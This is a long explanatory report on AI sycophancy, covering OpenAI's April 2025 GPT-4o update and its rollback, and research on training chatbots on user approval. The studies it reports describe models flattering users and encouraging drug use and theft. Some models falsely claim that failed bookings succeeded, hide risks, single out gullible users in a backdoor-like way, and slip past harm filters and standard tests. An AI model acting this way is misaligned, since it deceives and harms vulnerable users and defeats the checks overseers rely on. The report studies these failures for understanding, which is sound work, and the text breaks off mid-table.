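OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of its two explanations, reports five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, engineers often test many small training changes separately, then combine them into a single model. The company expected users to notice little change from the April update and did little to announce it, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that it had improved both intelligence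 and personality.

Users complained at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, describes a user who jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". More worryingly, when a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". Bloomberg reported that exchange, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions widespread reports that the model was supporting outright delusions.

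OpenAI said that, besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, and it linked this behaviour to risks for mental health and to emotional over-reliance. A rule against flattery alone would not cover all of this. A filter for compliments might catch the reply about the cereal cafe, but it would miss a reply that agrees with an angry man that his brother cheated him and urges him to ring his brother tonight and say so, because that reply contains no praise. In both cases the model amplifies what the user brought to the conversation, but the wording has little in common.

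By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it reduced the problem without retraining by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that Altman said on 29 April that free users already had the old version back and paying users would get it later that day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter explanation, so even a fault that lasted less than a week could reach many people.

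### How a new reward signal tipped the balance

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's principles, and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. It also included changes meant to give the model fresher data and improve its use of memory (what ChatGPT retains from a user's earlier conversations). OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but it believed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

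An invented example makes the arithmetic clear. Suppose that the man with the food stall asks about his plan, and the model in training writes two replies, a candid one that points out the gaps in the plan and a flattering one that praises it. The candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on approval, while the flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval carries a weight of w and the primary signal carries the rest, the totals are:

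- candid reply = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w
- flattering reply = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

| Weight of approval | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 1/3 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The flattering reply wins once approval carries more than one third of the weight, although the primary signal still prefers candour.

The example can also show how changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Say the engineers give approval a weight of 0.3, just below the threshold. The candid reply wins by 0.71 to 0.69. They then add a third signal that rewards up-to-date information and give it a weight of 0.2, which lowers the primary signal's weight from 0.7 to 0.5. Both replies are equally up to date, so the new signal adds the same amount to each. Leaving out that shared amount, the candid reply now scores 0.55 and the flattering one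 0.57. Flattery wins in this example whenever approval has more than half the primary signal's weight, and the third signal pushed approval past that point without changing approval's own weight. An engineer who tested the third signal without the approval signal would have seen the candid reply win comfortably.

OpenAI has not published its real weights or said what its primary signal measures, so nobody outside the company can check how realistic the example is. Meta's experiment with hearts is at least consistent with it, since helpfulness fell as the team gave the hearts more weight. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so a company that removed the thumbs data altogether would miss real errors.

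The diagnosis is provisional. OpenAI called it an "early assessment" a week after the release. The obvious test would be to retrain the same model without the thumbs signal and see whether the flattery disappears, but OpenAI reports no such test in either explanation. The company had seen cases in which memory made the effects of sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. The two explanations also differ slightly. OpenAI first described thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models, then three days later as an additional signal introduced with this update. The software developer Simon Willison, in a short commentary on the second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025), was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not trained on the ratings in this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of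 years. OpenAI may have used them earlier in some other form.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the cause more bluntly, reporting that OpenAI's teams examined what went into the update and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. This supports the published account but is hardly independent of it, because it comes from the same company's investigation.

### The checks before launch

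OpenAI released a sycophantic model even though its Model Spec, the company's list of principles for its models, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Each of the company's checks before launch either did not test for sycophancy or could not stop the release.

The offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of prompts before users see it, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but OpenAI later conceded that the evaluations had not been broad or deep enough to catch sycophantic behaviour.

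The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user, along with high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. A man who asks for an opinion on his food stall is not malicious, and his question would not obviously count as high-stakes. OpenAI also tested for some misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deception and made-up facts, but used the results more to track overall progress than to hold back a release.

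OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at thumbs ratings, which of two replies people preferred, and patterns of use. The test appeared to show that people liked the model. But training had rewarded the model for earning thumbs-ups, so a test that counted them was likely to favour it. If approval is a faulty proxy, measuring it again on different users repeats the error. A useful check would have needed another standard, such as an expert's opinion of whether the praised plans were any good.

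Only the hands-on testing gave a warning. Before each launch, experienced OpenAI staff talk to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks", and some of them said that the new version felt slightly off. OpenAI says that the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The *New York Times*, however, reported that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had also found the version off, according to one of its members. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. According to the newspaper, the team objected that the model was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. If that is right, people inside OpenAI had identified the behaviour before the public did.

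OpenAI ran no test that specifically measured sycophancy before deployment. Its researchers were studying related issues such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the review. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic, a competitor, had already developed a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI's managers had to weigh good evaluation scores and an A/B test in which users liked the model against the impressions of a few colleagues. They launched the model, which the company later described as "the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the human testers.

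The update went wrong even though the people who wrote the rule had foreseen the behaviour, as with the list from Google DeepMind. A sycophancy test with a pass mark, and a manager obliged to respect the result, might well have stopped the update, whether or not the European Union's ban on manipulative techniques would have covered it. How well such a test would work depends on what it includes, since one built around unearned compliments could pass a model that urges people to act on their anger.

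OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its review and to treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test results were good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain models early and to announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

In its first post, OpenAI proposed a different kind of remedy. It wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This is an improvement if people come to regret flattery, but they may be satisfied for months before they do, as the man with the food stall may be.

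### Retention and the choice between versions

OpenAI did not say in either post whether the update brought people back more often. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial among colleagues who cared more about impressive research than about usage. They also report that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure.

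For the April update, engineers created many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. They tested the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety with users. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team thought HH was off, but OpenAI released it.

The thumbs signal measures approval, so OpenAI did not train the model to maximize retention. According to the *Times*, the company considered retention afterwards, when it compared finished versions. Such selection can still matter, as Krueger and colleagues found, but OpenAI made a single comparison among a few candidates, which is much simpler than the selection they simulated. It is unclear from the employees' accounts how much the return rate contributed to the decision. People may also have come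 back to HH because it was more useful for their work. Speaking of the metric in general, OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told the reporters that returning users show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". YouTube reasoned similarly about watch time in 2012.

The quick reversal is the best argument against making too much of the case. Users noticed the flattery, complained publicly, and had the old model back in less than a week, without help from any regulator. Facebook's staff had spent years arguing over a ranking score with similar faults. But the complaints were about a version so extreme that people shared its replies as jokes, and the version that replaced it also had problems. OpenAI went back to a late-March release known internally as GG, which had improved the model's mathematics, science and coding. Altman had said publicly that "the last couple of" updates, which included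 GG, were too sycophantic. As early as March, he and other leaders had received strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The reporters describe the chatbot as an echo chamber for some users throughout the spring and summer of 2025. These are only the cases journalists could find, so we can't use them to estimate how often such crises occur. We also can't tell from them which version or reward signal contributed to any particular crisis. HH was in use for only a few days, and most of that period fell outside them. Milder sycophancy may have caused some of the harm, and if it did, public ridicule did little to prevent it.

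It is also unclear whether most users disliked HH. The people in the A/B test liked it, and the complaints came from what the *Times* calls OpenAI's most vocal users. Opinion was still divided later that year. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) covers 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT between July and December 2025. It estimates that 9.5% of the discussion expressed negative feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour and 10% expressed positive ones. These figures are rough because they are based on counting words from prepared lists. Some people who welcomed the validation were dealing with trauma or isolation, and a few credited it with saving their lives. Others tried to turn it off with custom instructions. One had been convinced by ChatGPT's praise that a project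 would succeed, then lost all motivation on learning how freely it praised everyone.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time, without advance notice. Willison (2025) noted the next day in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that conversations begun with GPT-4o now opened in GPT-5. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the new model validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking.

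Users protested immediately. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, one user wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and some of the darkest periods of their life. Others missed using it for creative writing and role-play. On 8 August Altman promised to bring the model back for subscribers and to watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep it. By 12 August all paying users could select it again.

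These users were asking for a model whose warmth they had got used to over a longer time, not for HH, which had been gone for more than three months. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts on X that carried the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something close to one, 13% described depending on it for work, and some did both. Many also objected to losing the choice. Posts that objected more forcefully tended to use the language of rights, though Lai treats that as an association, not proof of what drove the protest. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who write for an audience may exaggerate their grief. The posts show that such attachment exists and how people who feel it describe it, but not how common it was among ChatGPT's hundreds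 of millions of users.

The protest lasted, and Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag up to March 2026. Users complained about how OpenAI managed the model as well as about its personality. In September 2025 Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to a different model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. This is a sensible safety precaution, but it meant that people attached to GPT-4o could lose it during the conversations in which they most wanted it.

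OpenAI also changed its newer models in response. When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's final retirement in January 2026, it said that feedback from the model's supporters had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had improved personalities and let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm. Users' approval can influence a chatbot without being part of a reward signal, because managers respond to it when they decide what to build. OpenAI's managers had a commercial reason to respond. In October 2025, according to four employees who spoke to the *Times*, Turley told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

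OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, although business customers could use it inside custom chatbots until 3 April. Its reason was that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Fortune (2026) put this at about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users, while To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a republished *Wall Street Journal* report, puts it at possibly hundreds of thousands. The percentage probably understates how many people would have chosen the model, because by then only subscribers paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to pick it from a submenu for each new chat.

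The same report cites people briefed on the decision, who said OpenAI also retired GPT-4o because its officials had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move users to safer models. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which also draws on the *Journal*, adds that the company had credited GPT-4o with large jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. On this account, OpenAI gave up a popular product partly for safety, but only after most of its users had moved to a successor.

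Software developers could still use some versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but the company removed the one closest to the ChatGPT version on 17 February. A petition to keep the model in the app gathered more than 20,000 signatures, according to The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o*. Supporters were still campaigning in October 2026, and one proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that others could run it. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese report on the campaign, said the oldest remaining version would be removed on 23 October. The rest will be removed on 14 January 2027 if Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), an article on a small technology site, is correct.

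Sycophancy may not explain all this loyalty, since people may become attached to any model they use every day, and resent losing it, whether or not it flatters them. Users protested again in November 2026, when OpenAI set a retirement date for a much later model (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, TechRadar). They called the change painful and the replacement model inferior.

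## An experiment that trained models on simulated users' approval

OpenAI partly blamed users' thumbs-up ratings for the problems with its GPT-4o update, but it did not report training the same model with and without those ratings. About six months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had run a simpler test of the same idea in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), which they presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They trained a well-behaved chatbot to win the approval of simulated users and compared its behaviour before and after.

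They were looking for what they call feedback gaming, in which a model earns good ratings in ways that do not serve the person giving them. This requires gameable users, people whom a system can lead to give positive feedback through harmful means. People may be gameable because they enjoy agreement, because they rate a reply before its bad effects show, or because they cannot see what the chatbot has done. The man with the food stall is gameable because he approved of the praise before finding out whether his plan worked.

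### The training loop

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Standard RLHF requires people to compare two replies to the same prompt, which users of a real product rarely do. They therefore used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single replies labelled good or bad, much like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

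In each round, the current model talked to simulated users. The researchers told a language model, usually another copy of Llama, to take the user's point of view and rate the replies from 1 to 10. They kept only the best-rated sixteenth of conversations, as thumbs-up examples, and the worst-rated sixteenth, as thumbs-down examples. KTO then made the model more likely to produce replies like the thumbs-up examples and less likely to produce replies like the thumbs-down ones. The researchers repeated the process with the updated model until ratings stopped rising.

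Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations so that the chatbot would have to learn general strategies rather than memorize particular cases. The chatbot received no instruction to manipulate anyone. It could find better-rated replies only through random variation in its own output, and its safety training favoured the opposite behaviour in many of these situations, so the experiment could easily have failed to produce anything harmful.

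### Four settings and what the model learned in each

In the therapy setting, simulated users described a problem such as gambling, drinking or theft and wanted encouragement to carry on. The chatbot advised against it before training but encouraged them afterwards, often warmly. One user, a pharmacist, was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and told her how to avoid being noticed.

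In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking or online gambling. A language model estimated how likely each user was to go ahead after reading the chatbot's reply. Users who went ahead had a good experience, which tended to raise their ratings of the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users took the harmful action.

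In the booking setting, the chatbot tried to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, and the booking tool always returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to rate the chatbot poorly when it mentioned the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had never tried, or to raise doubts about the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

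In the political setting, users asked questions that revealed their views, which ranged from socialist to alt-right. The chatbot already tended to agree with them, and training made it agree strongly with even the most extreme opinions.

Most of these behaviours appeared within a few rounds and then became more pronounced. Some carried over to situations the model had not been trained on. For instance, a model trained only in the advice setting also lied consistently about bookings.

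A rule based on the Google DeepMind list would have covered much of what the chatbot learned to do when every user was gameable. The false booking confirmations are misrepresentation, the omission of risks is a form of cherry-picking, and the political replies are sycophancy. The harder cases arose when the researchers changed which users were gameable or tried to suppress the behaviour.

### Targeting a small minority of users

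Every user in the booking setting is gameable, because none of them can see the error. It is less plausible that every user in the therapy setting would reward harmful encouragement, because many people who ask for help want to hear difficult truths. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed gameable and non-gameable simulated users, and gave the chatbot short notes about each one, like those a commercial assistant's memory feature might store. The notes described gameable users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

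When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating everyone else well. The researchers found little sign that the effect would fade if the group were even smaller.

An invented example shows why training can favour this. Suppose that ordinary users approve of 80% of candid replies and 10% of harmful ones, while gameable users approve of 30% of candid replies and 90% of harmful ones. If 2% of users are gameable, the average approval is:

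| Policy | Calculation | Average approval |
|---|---|---|
| Candour to everyone | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3 | 0.790 |
| Harmful replies to everyone | 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 | 0.116 |
| Harmful replies to gameable users only | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 | 0.802 |

Targeting scores 0.012 higher. A company with enough ratings could detect a difference of that size in an A/B test, but it would look like a slight improvement in the product. Nothing has changed for 98% of users, and the other 2% are happier with the replies they get. Complaints wouldn't alert the company either, unless they came from somebody close to one of those users.

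The gain from targeting depends on telling gameable users from ordinary ones. With these numbers, even a chatbot that recognizes every gameable user loses approval overall if it gives harmful replies to more than about one in 57 ordinary users, because each mistake loses more approval than each success adds. This protection is fragile, because if half of all users were gameable, a chatbot could make many more mistakes and still gain approval overall.

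The researchers also tested how much information the chatbot needed to treat gameable users differently, with half the users gameable. When the only sign of a user's group was a favourite colour, red or blue, it learned to do so even faster than it had from notes about gullibility. When there were no notes and both groups began with identical messages, it could distinguish them only from the rest of the conversation. It then gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with ordinary ones. In the invented example, those rates would raise average approval from 0.55 to 0.705 if half the users were gameable, but lower it from 0.790 to 0.662 if only 2% were. The result with 2% gameable users therefore depends on clear signs of who is gameable, which the notes in that experiment supplied. A commercial assistant that remembers months of conversation may have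 such signs too.

Williams and colleagues compare the outcome to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Attackers usually plant backdoors on purpose, but ordinary training on approval produced this one. Because the behaviour is hidden, even a well-worded rule against it would be hard to enforce. Nearly any rule against manipulation would forbid encouraging a gullible person to take drugs, but an inspector who posed as an ordinary user would never see the chatbot do it.

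### Safety data, filters and substitution

The researchers tried two ways of keeping the benefits of user feedback while preventing the harm. One was to mix examples from two publicly available safety datasets into the training data. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples.

The researchers also tried having a judge, GPT-4o-mini, inspect conversations and remove harmful ones before the chatbot trained on them. One version of the judge had a general instruction to look for harm, and another had a written set of principles. A third rated harm from 1 to 5 and rejected anything above 2. In another, the researchers used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no method was consistently the best.

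Filtering failed in different ways in different settings. In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to give consistently harmful replies. It apparently learned them from the borderline conversations that remained, which pushed it in the same direction even though the judge had applied its standard correctly.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking at all. The judge could see the failed attempt. It had been told that the user could not, and that hiding errors from the user was an example of deception, but it still let much of the steering through.

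This result matters for any rule that bans one behaviour at a time. The filter removed the reward for lying, but admitting an error still earned poor ratings, so training produced another way to avoid admitting it. The substitute was also harder to prohibit. A false confirmation is always wrong, and the customer will eventually find out, but a good travel agent might ask about the weather. A ban on discouraging customers would also prohibit honest warnings. The company could instead stop marking the chatbot down for reporting errors honestly, which would remove the incentive for the lie, the steering, and substitutes that nobody has thought of yet.

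Filtering reduced harm in several settings, so the experiment does not show that rules against particular behaviours are useless. A later study, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), tests a longer list of such rules more directly. It trained two small Qwen models to argue the prosecution's case in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. The reward was how far a simulated juror moved towards conviction. Each case came with a fixed set of evidence, which made invented evidence easy to identify.

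Rewarding persuasion alone made the models more persuasive with a sceptical juror, but also less honest. The smaller model moved the juror's belief by 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.49 before training. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Some legitimate strategies, such as logical argument, were also associated with success, but the reward did not distinguish them from fabrication.

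Wei and colleagues then compared several remedies based on a list of 11 forbidden strategies, including false information, threats and creating dependency. Describing these in the instructions reduced their use by 6% in one model and 14% in the other before training, but the effect faded during training. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes identified a strategy as prohibited just before they used it. Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each forbidden strategy a model used worked much better, cutting the average number used by 57% and 55%. With this penalty, the models became only about a quarter more persuasive through training.

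The penalty reduced coercive strategies, such as pressing the juror to change a belief, more than it reduced distortions of the evidence. The same judge supplied the penalty and measured the improvement, so the models may partly have learned to avoid what that judge could recognize. The count covers only the 11 strategies, so it would miss a shift to some other harmful tactic, as happened in the booking setting. Wei and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete, and it omits flattery. Still, putting the list in the reward clearly did more than putting it in the instructions. This suggests that a rule against techniques has more effect when a company has to build it into training than when the company only tells the finished model how to behave.

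### Why standard tests missed the change

Williams and colleagues also ran their trained models through public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. One sycophancy test measures whether the model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user suggests an answer. Another measures whether the model's feedback on an argument, a mathematical solution or a poem is more positive when users say they wrote it. In the toxicity test, the model completes unfinished sentences.

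The scores often hardly changed, even for models that had learned to encourage drug use or theft. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model. Adding safety data improved test scores without making the models much safer in the therapy setting, so a company that relied on the scores could conclude that it had fixed the problem.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests after its GPT-4o update, and such tests may well detect a model that flatters everyone. These results suggest that they can miss one that flatters only some people or only in certain situations. Tests built on quiz questions and poems also differ greatly from conversations about addiction. An evaluator would do better to examine conversations like those the model trained on, including ones with vulnerable users, and have a judge look for harm. Usually only the company has access to such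 conversations, and Williams and colleagues found that judges still missed the subtler steering in the booking and advice settings.

### Reasoning that justifies the reward

To see how the trained therapy model would explain its behaviour, the researchers told it to write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, though in rare cases its reasoning mentioned exploiting the user's vulnerability. In one extreme case, the model was given notes stating that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine. Only one of its 20 replies advised him against it. In some of the others, the model dismissed the doctors, and in at least one it misread the notes as meaning he would die without the drug.

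These passages are weak evidence of the intent that some definitions of manipulation require, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its answer. The researchers had also used an extreme prompt that told the model to keep questioning its motives until it reached their root, since milder prompts produced vague explanations. They suggest that the model had absorbed the kind of justification it had learned to give users. If so, a regulator that asked such a model about its purpose might receive a sincere-sounding account of its concern for the user.

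Wei and colleagues also found that as training progressed, their models became worse at recognizing their own inventions as false, so some of the fabrication looked more like error than deliberate deception. Training the models to detect fabrications made them almost perfectly accurate at it but barely reduced their use of forbidden strategies. A rule that covers only knowing deception could therefore miss some false claims, and requiring models to be able to recognize falsehoods would not stop them from making false claims.

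### What simulated users can and cannot establish

The experiment supports the claim that training on approval can turn a well-behaved chatbot into a manipulative one. It does not show how often this would happen in a commercial product, and several features of the experiment made manipulation more likely.

A language model played the users who rewarded harmful replies, following instructions the researchers wrote. The researchers acknowledge that harmful actions in the advice setting lead to good experiences and higher ratings with unrealistic reliability, and that real booking tools do not fail every time. They argue that a model can learn to target users who give this kind of feedback even if they are only a small fraction of real users. That is reasonable, but it matters how clearly the model can identify such users and how often they leave feedback.

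The main experiments also rewarded only approval, apart from a small penalty for length, whereas OpenAI and Meta combine users' reactions with scores for helpfulness and safety. Mixing in safety data roughly approximates this, but it does not score every reply for safety. The experiment therefore shows which direction approval pushes a model more clearly than it shows how much a company would have to do to counteract it.

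Other features of the experiment may have made the harm less likely. KTO explores new behaviour only by chance, and a more capable method might find better strategies. Training conversations lasted only one or two turns. The researchers tried up to ten turns but found training too unstable to produce significantly more harm, so the experiment provides little evidence about dependence that develops over months.

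Llama-3-8B was small even by the standards of 2024. Williams and colleagues repeated the training with three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest more than three times its size, and problematic behaviour increased significantly in those too. The result is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one model, but all of these models are far less capable than current commercial ones. A more capable model might resist the training better, or it might be better at identifying gameable users.

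### Models trained to win customers, votes and attention

Other researchers have since found related effects with different models and rewards. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete for simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics based on Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements based on candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles. Each time, 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between two messages. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning messages. In a variant called text feedback, the models also learned to predict what each simulated person thought of the two messages.

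The trained models won more often than their original versions. With text feedback, the Qwen model won 57.5% of social media contests and the Llama model won 55.9% of sales contests. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for five kinds of harmful content. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged before and after training with text feedback.

| Content flagged | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
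|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Populism in elections | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

El and Zou emphasize relative increases. The one most likely to be quoted, a 189% rise in disinformation on social media, is a change from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. That is a large increase for a publisher of millions of posts, but more than 95% of the posts still passed the check. Llama produced less disinformation after training in the same setting. Counting populism as harmful is also debatable, since El and Zou accept that it can reflect genuine public sentiment.

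The researchers repeated the experiment with an audience described only by characteristics such as age, sex and income. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, by 18% and 19% on average. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The claim that competition consistently makes models less honest is therefore too strong, though the finding about sales pitches held up with both audiences.

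The falsehoods in the sales examples are ordinary. One product description for a watch case did not mention what the case was made of, and neither did the original model's pitch. After one kind of training, the model wrote a pitch promising "high-quality materials", and after training with text feedback, it wrote one promising soft silicone. A rule against this technique already exists, because American consumer law prohibits deceptive claims of this sort, and the instructions also told the models to stay truthful. The training changed how often a seller who relied on such a model would break the rule without deciding to.

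When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models through the company's own service, the service automatically rejected the election material, but they encountered no comparable restriction on sales or social media engagement. A restriction by subject is simple to apply, and it prevents the training itself instead of looking for particular techniques afterwards. This one, however, does not cover the commercial uses for which companies have the strongest reason to train on engagement.

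### Evidence from real people

El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama model and one from the version trained with text feedback, and asked which product they would rather buy. People chose the product described by the trained model in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to its result with simulated customers, so what the model learned from simulated people also worked on real ones. The test did not measure whether the descriptions misled them. Real customers who receive the wrong product can complain or return it, which might discourage some of the falsehoods if a company trained on that feedback.

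Williams and colleagues did not test their models on people, because repeated training on live users would have been expensive and, in settings such as therapy, possibly unethical. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. The stakes in that study were lower, and evaluators are in one respect harder to exploit than users. A model usually has no information about the evaluator who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on evaluators in general, whereas a user's messages and stored memories can reveal what works on that person.

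Companies have trained models on real users' reactions, including those of companion-app users. Meta's experiment with hearts offers some evidence of how well a model can predict such reactions. Han and colleagues used their reward model to predict the rate of hearts for each of ten earlier chatbot updates, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rates. They concluded that a company could use these predictions to decide which changes to release, as long as it also checked for helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

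Researchers are also developing ways to train directly on simulated engagement. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) acknowledges in its ethics statement that people could use such methods to optimize for addictive behaviour, and presents long-term satisfaction as the aim. Accurate simulation would let a company test a chatbot before exposing anyone to it, which could prevent harm. But Meta's correlation describes average reactions to whole updates. In the invented example, a company could predict average approval exactly and still be led to choose the version that harms 2% of users.

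## Experiments on flattering advice and the people who receive it

The simulated users in these training experiments rewarded harmful replies because researchers had instructed them to, and real people might behave differently. If people disliked advice that flattered them into bad decisions, training on their approval would discourage it, and companies would have little commercial reason to offer it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether people like such advice even when it makes them behave worse. Their paper, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, appeared in *Science* in March 2026. An October 2025 preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods in more detail.

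### How often chatbots side with the user

Earlier research mostly measured sycophancy as agreement with checkable claims, such as "Nice is the capital of France." Cheng and colleagues studied what they call social sycophancy, affirming the users themselves, including their actions and self-image. A chatbot can do this while disagreeing with what the user wrote, for example by telling someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" that they did what was right for them.

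The researchers gave three sets of prompts to 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers. One set contained 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with an answer from a Reddit user or a professional columnist. Another contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was in the wrong. The researchers used only posts whose writers were judged to be in the wrong. The third set contained 6,560 prompts describing potentially harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

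For the forum posts, the models had to answer with one of the forum's two verdicts. For the other prompts, GPT-4o labelled each reply. The researchers calculated the share of endorsements among replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected what the user had done or planned.

| Prompts | Endorsement by people | Average endorsement by models |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 39% | 48% "higher" |
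| Forum posts judged against the writer | 0% | 51% |
| Potentially harmful acts | not given | 47% |

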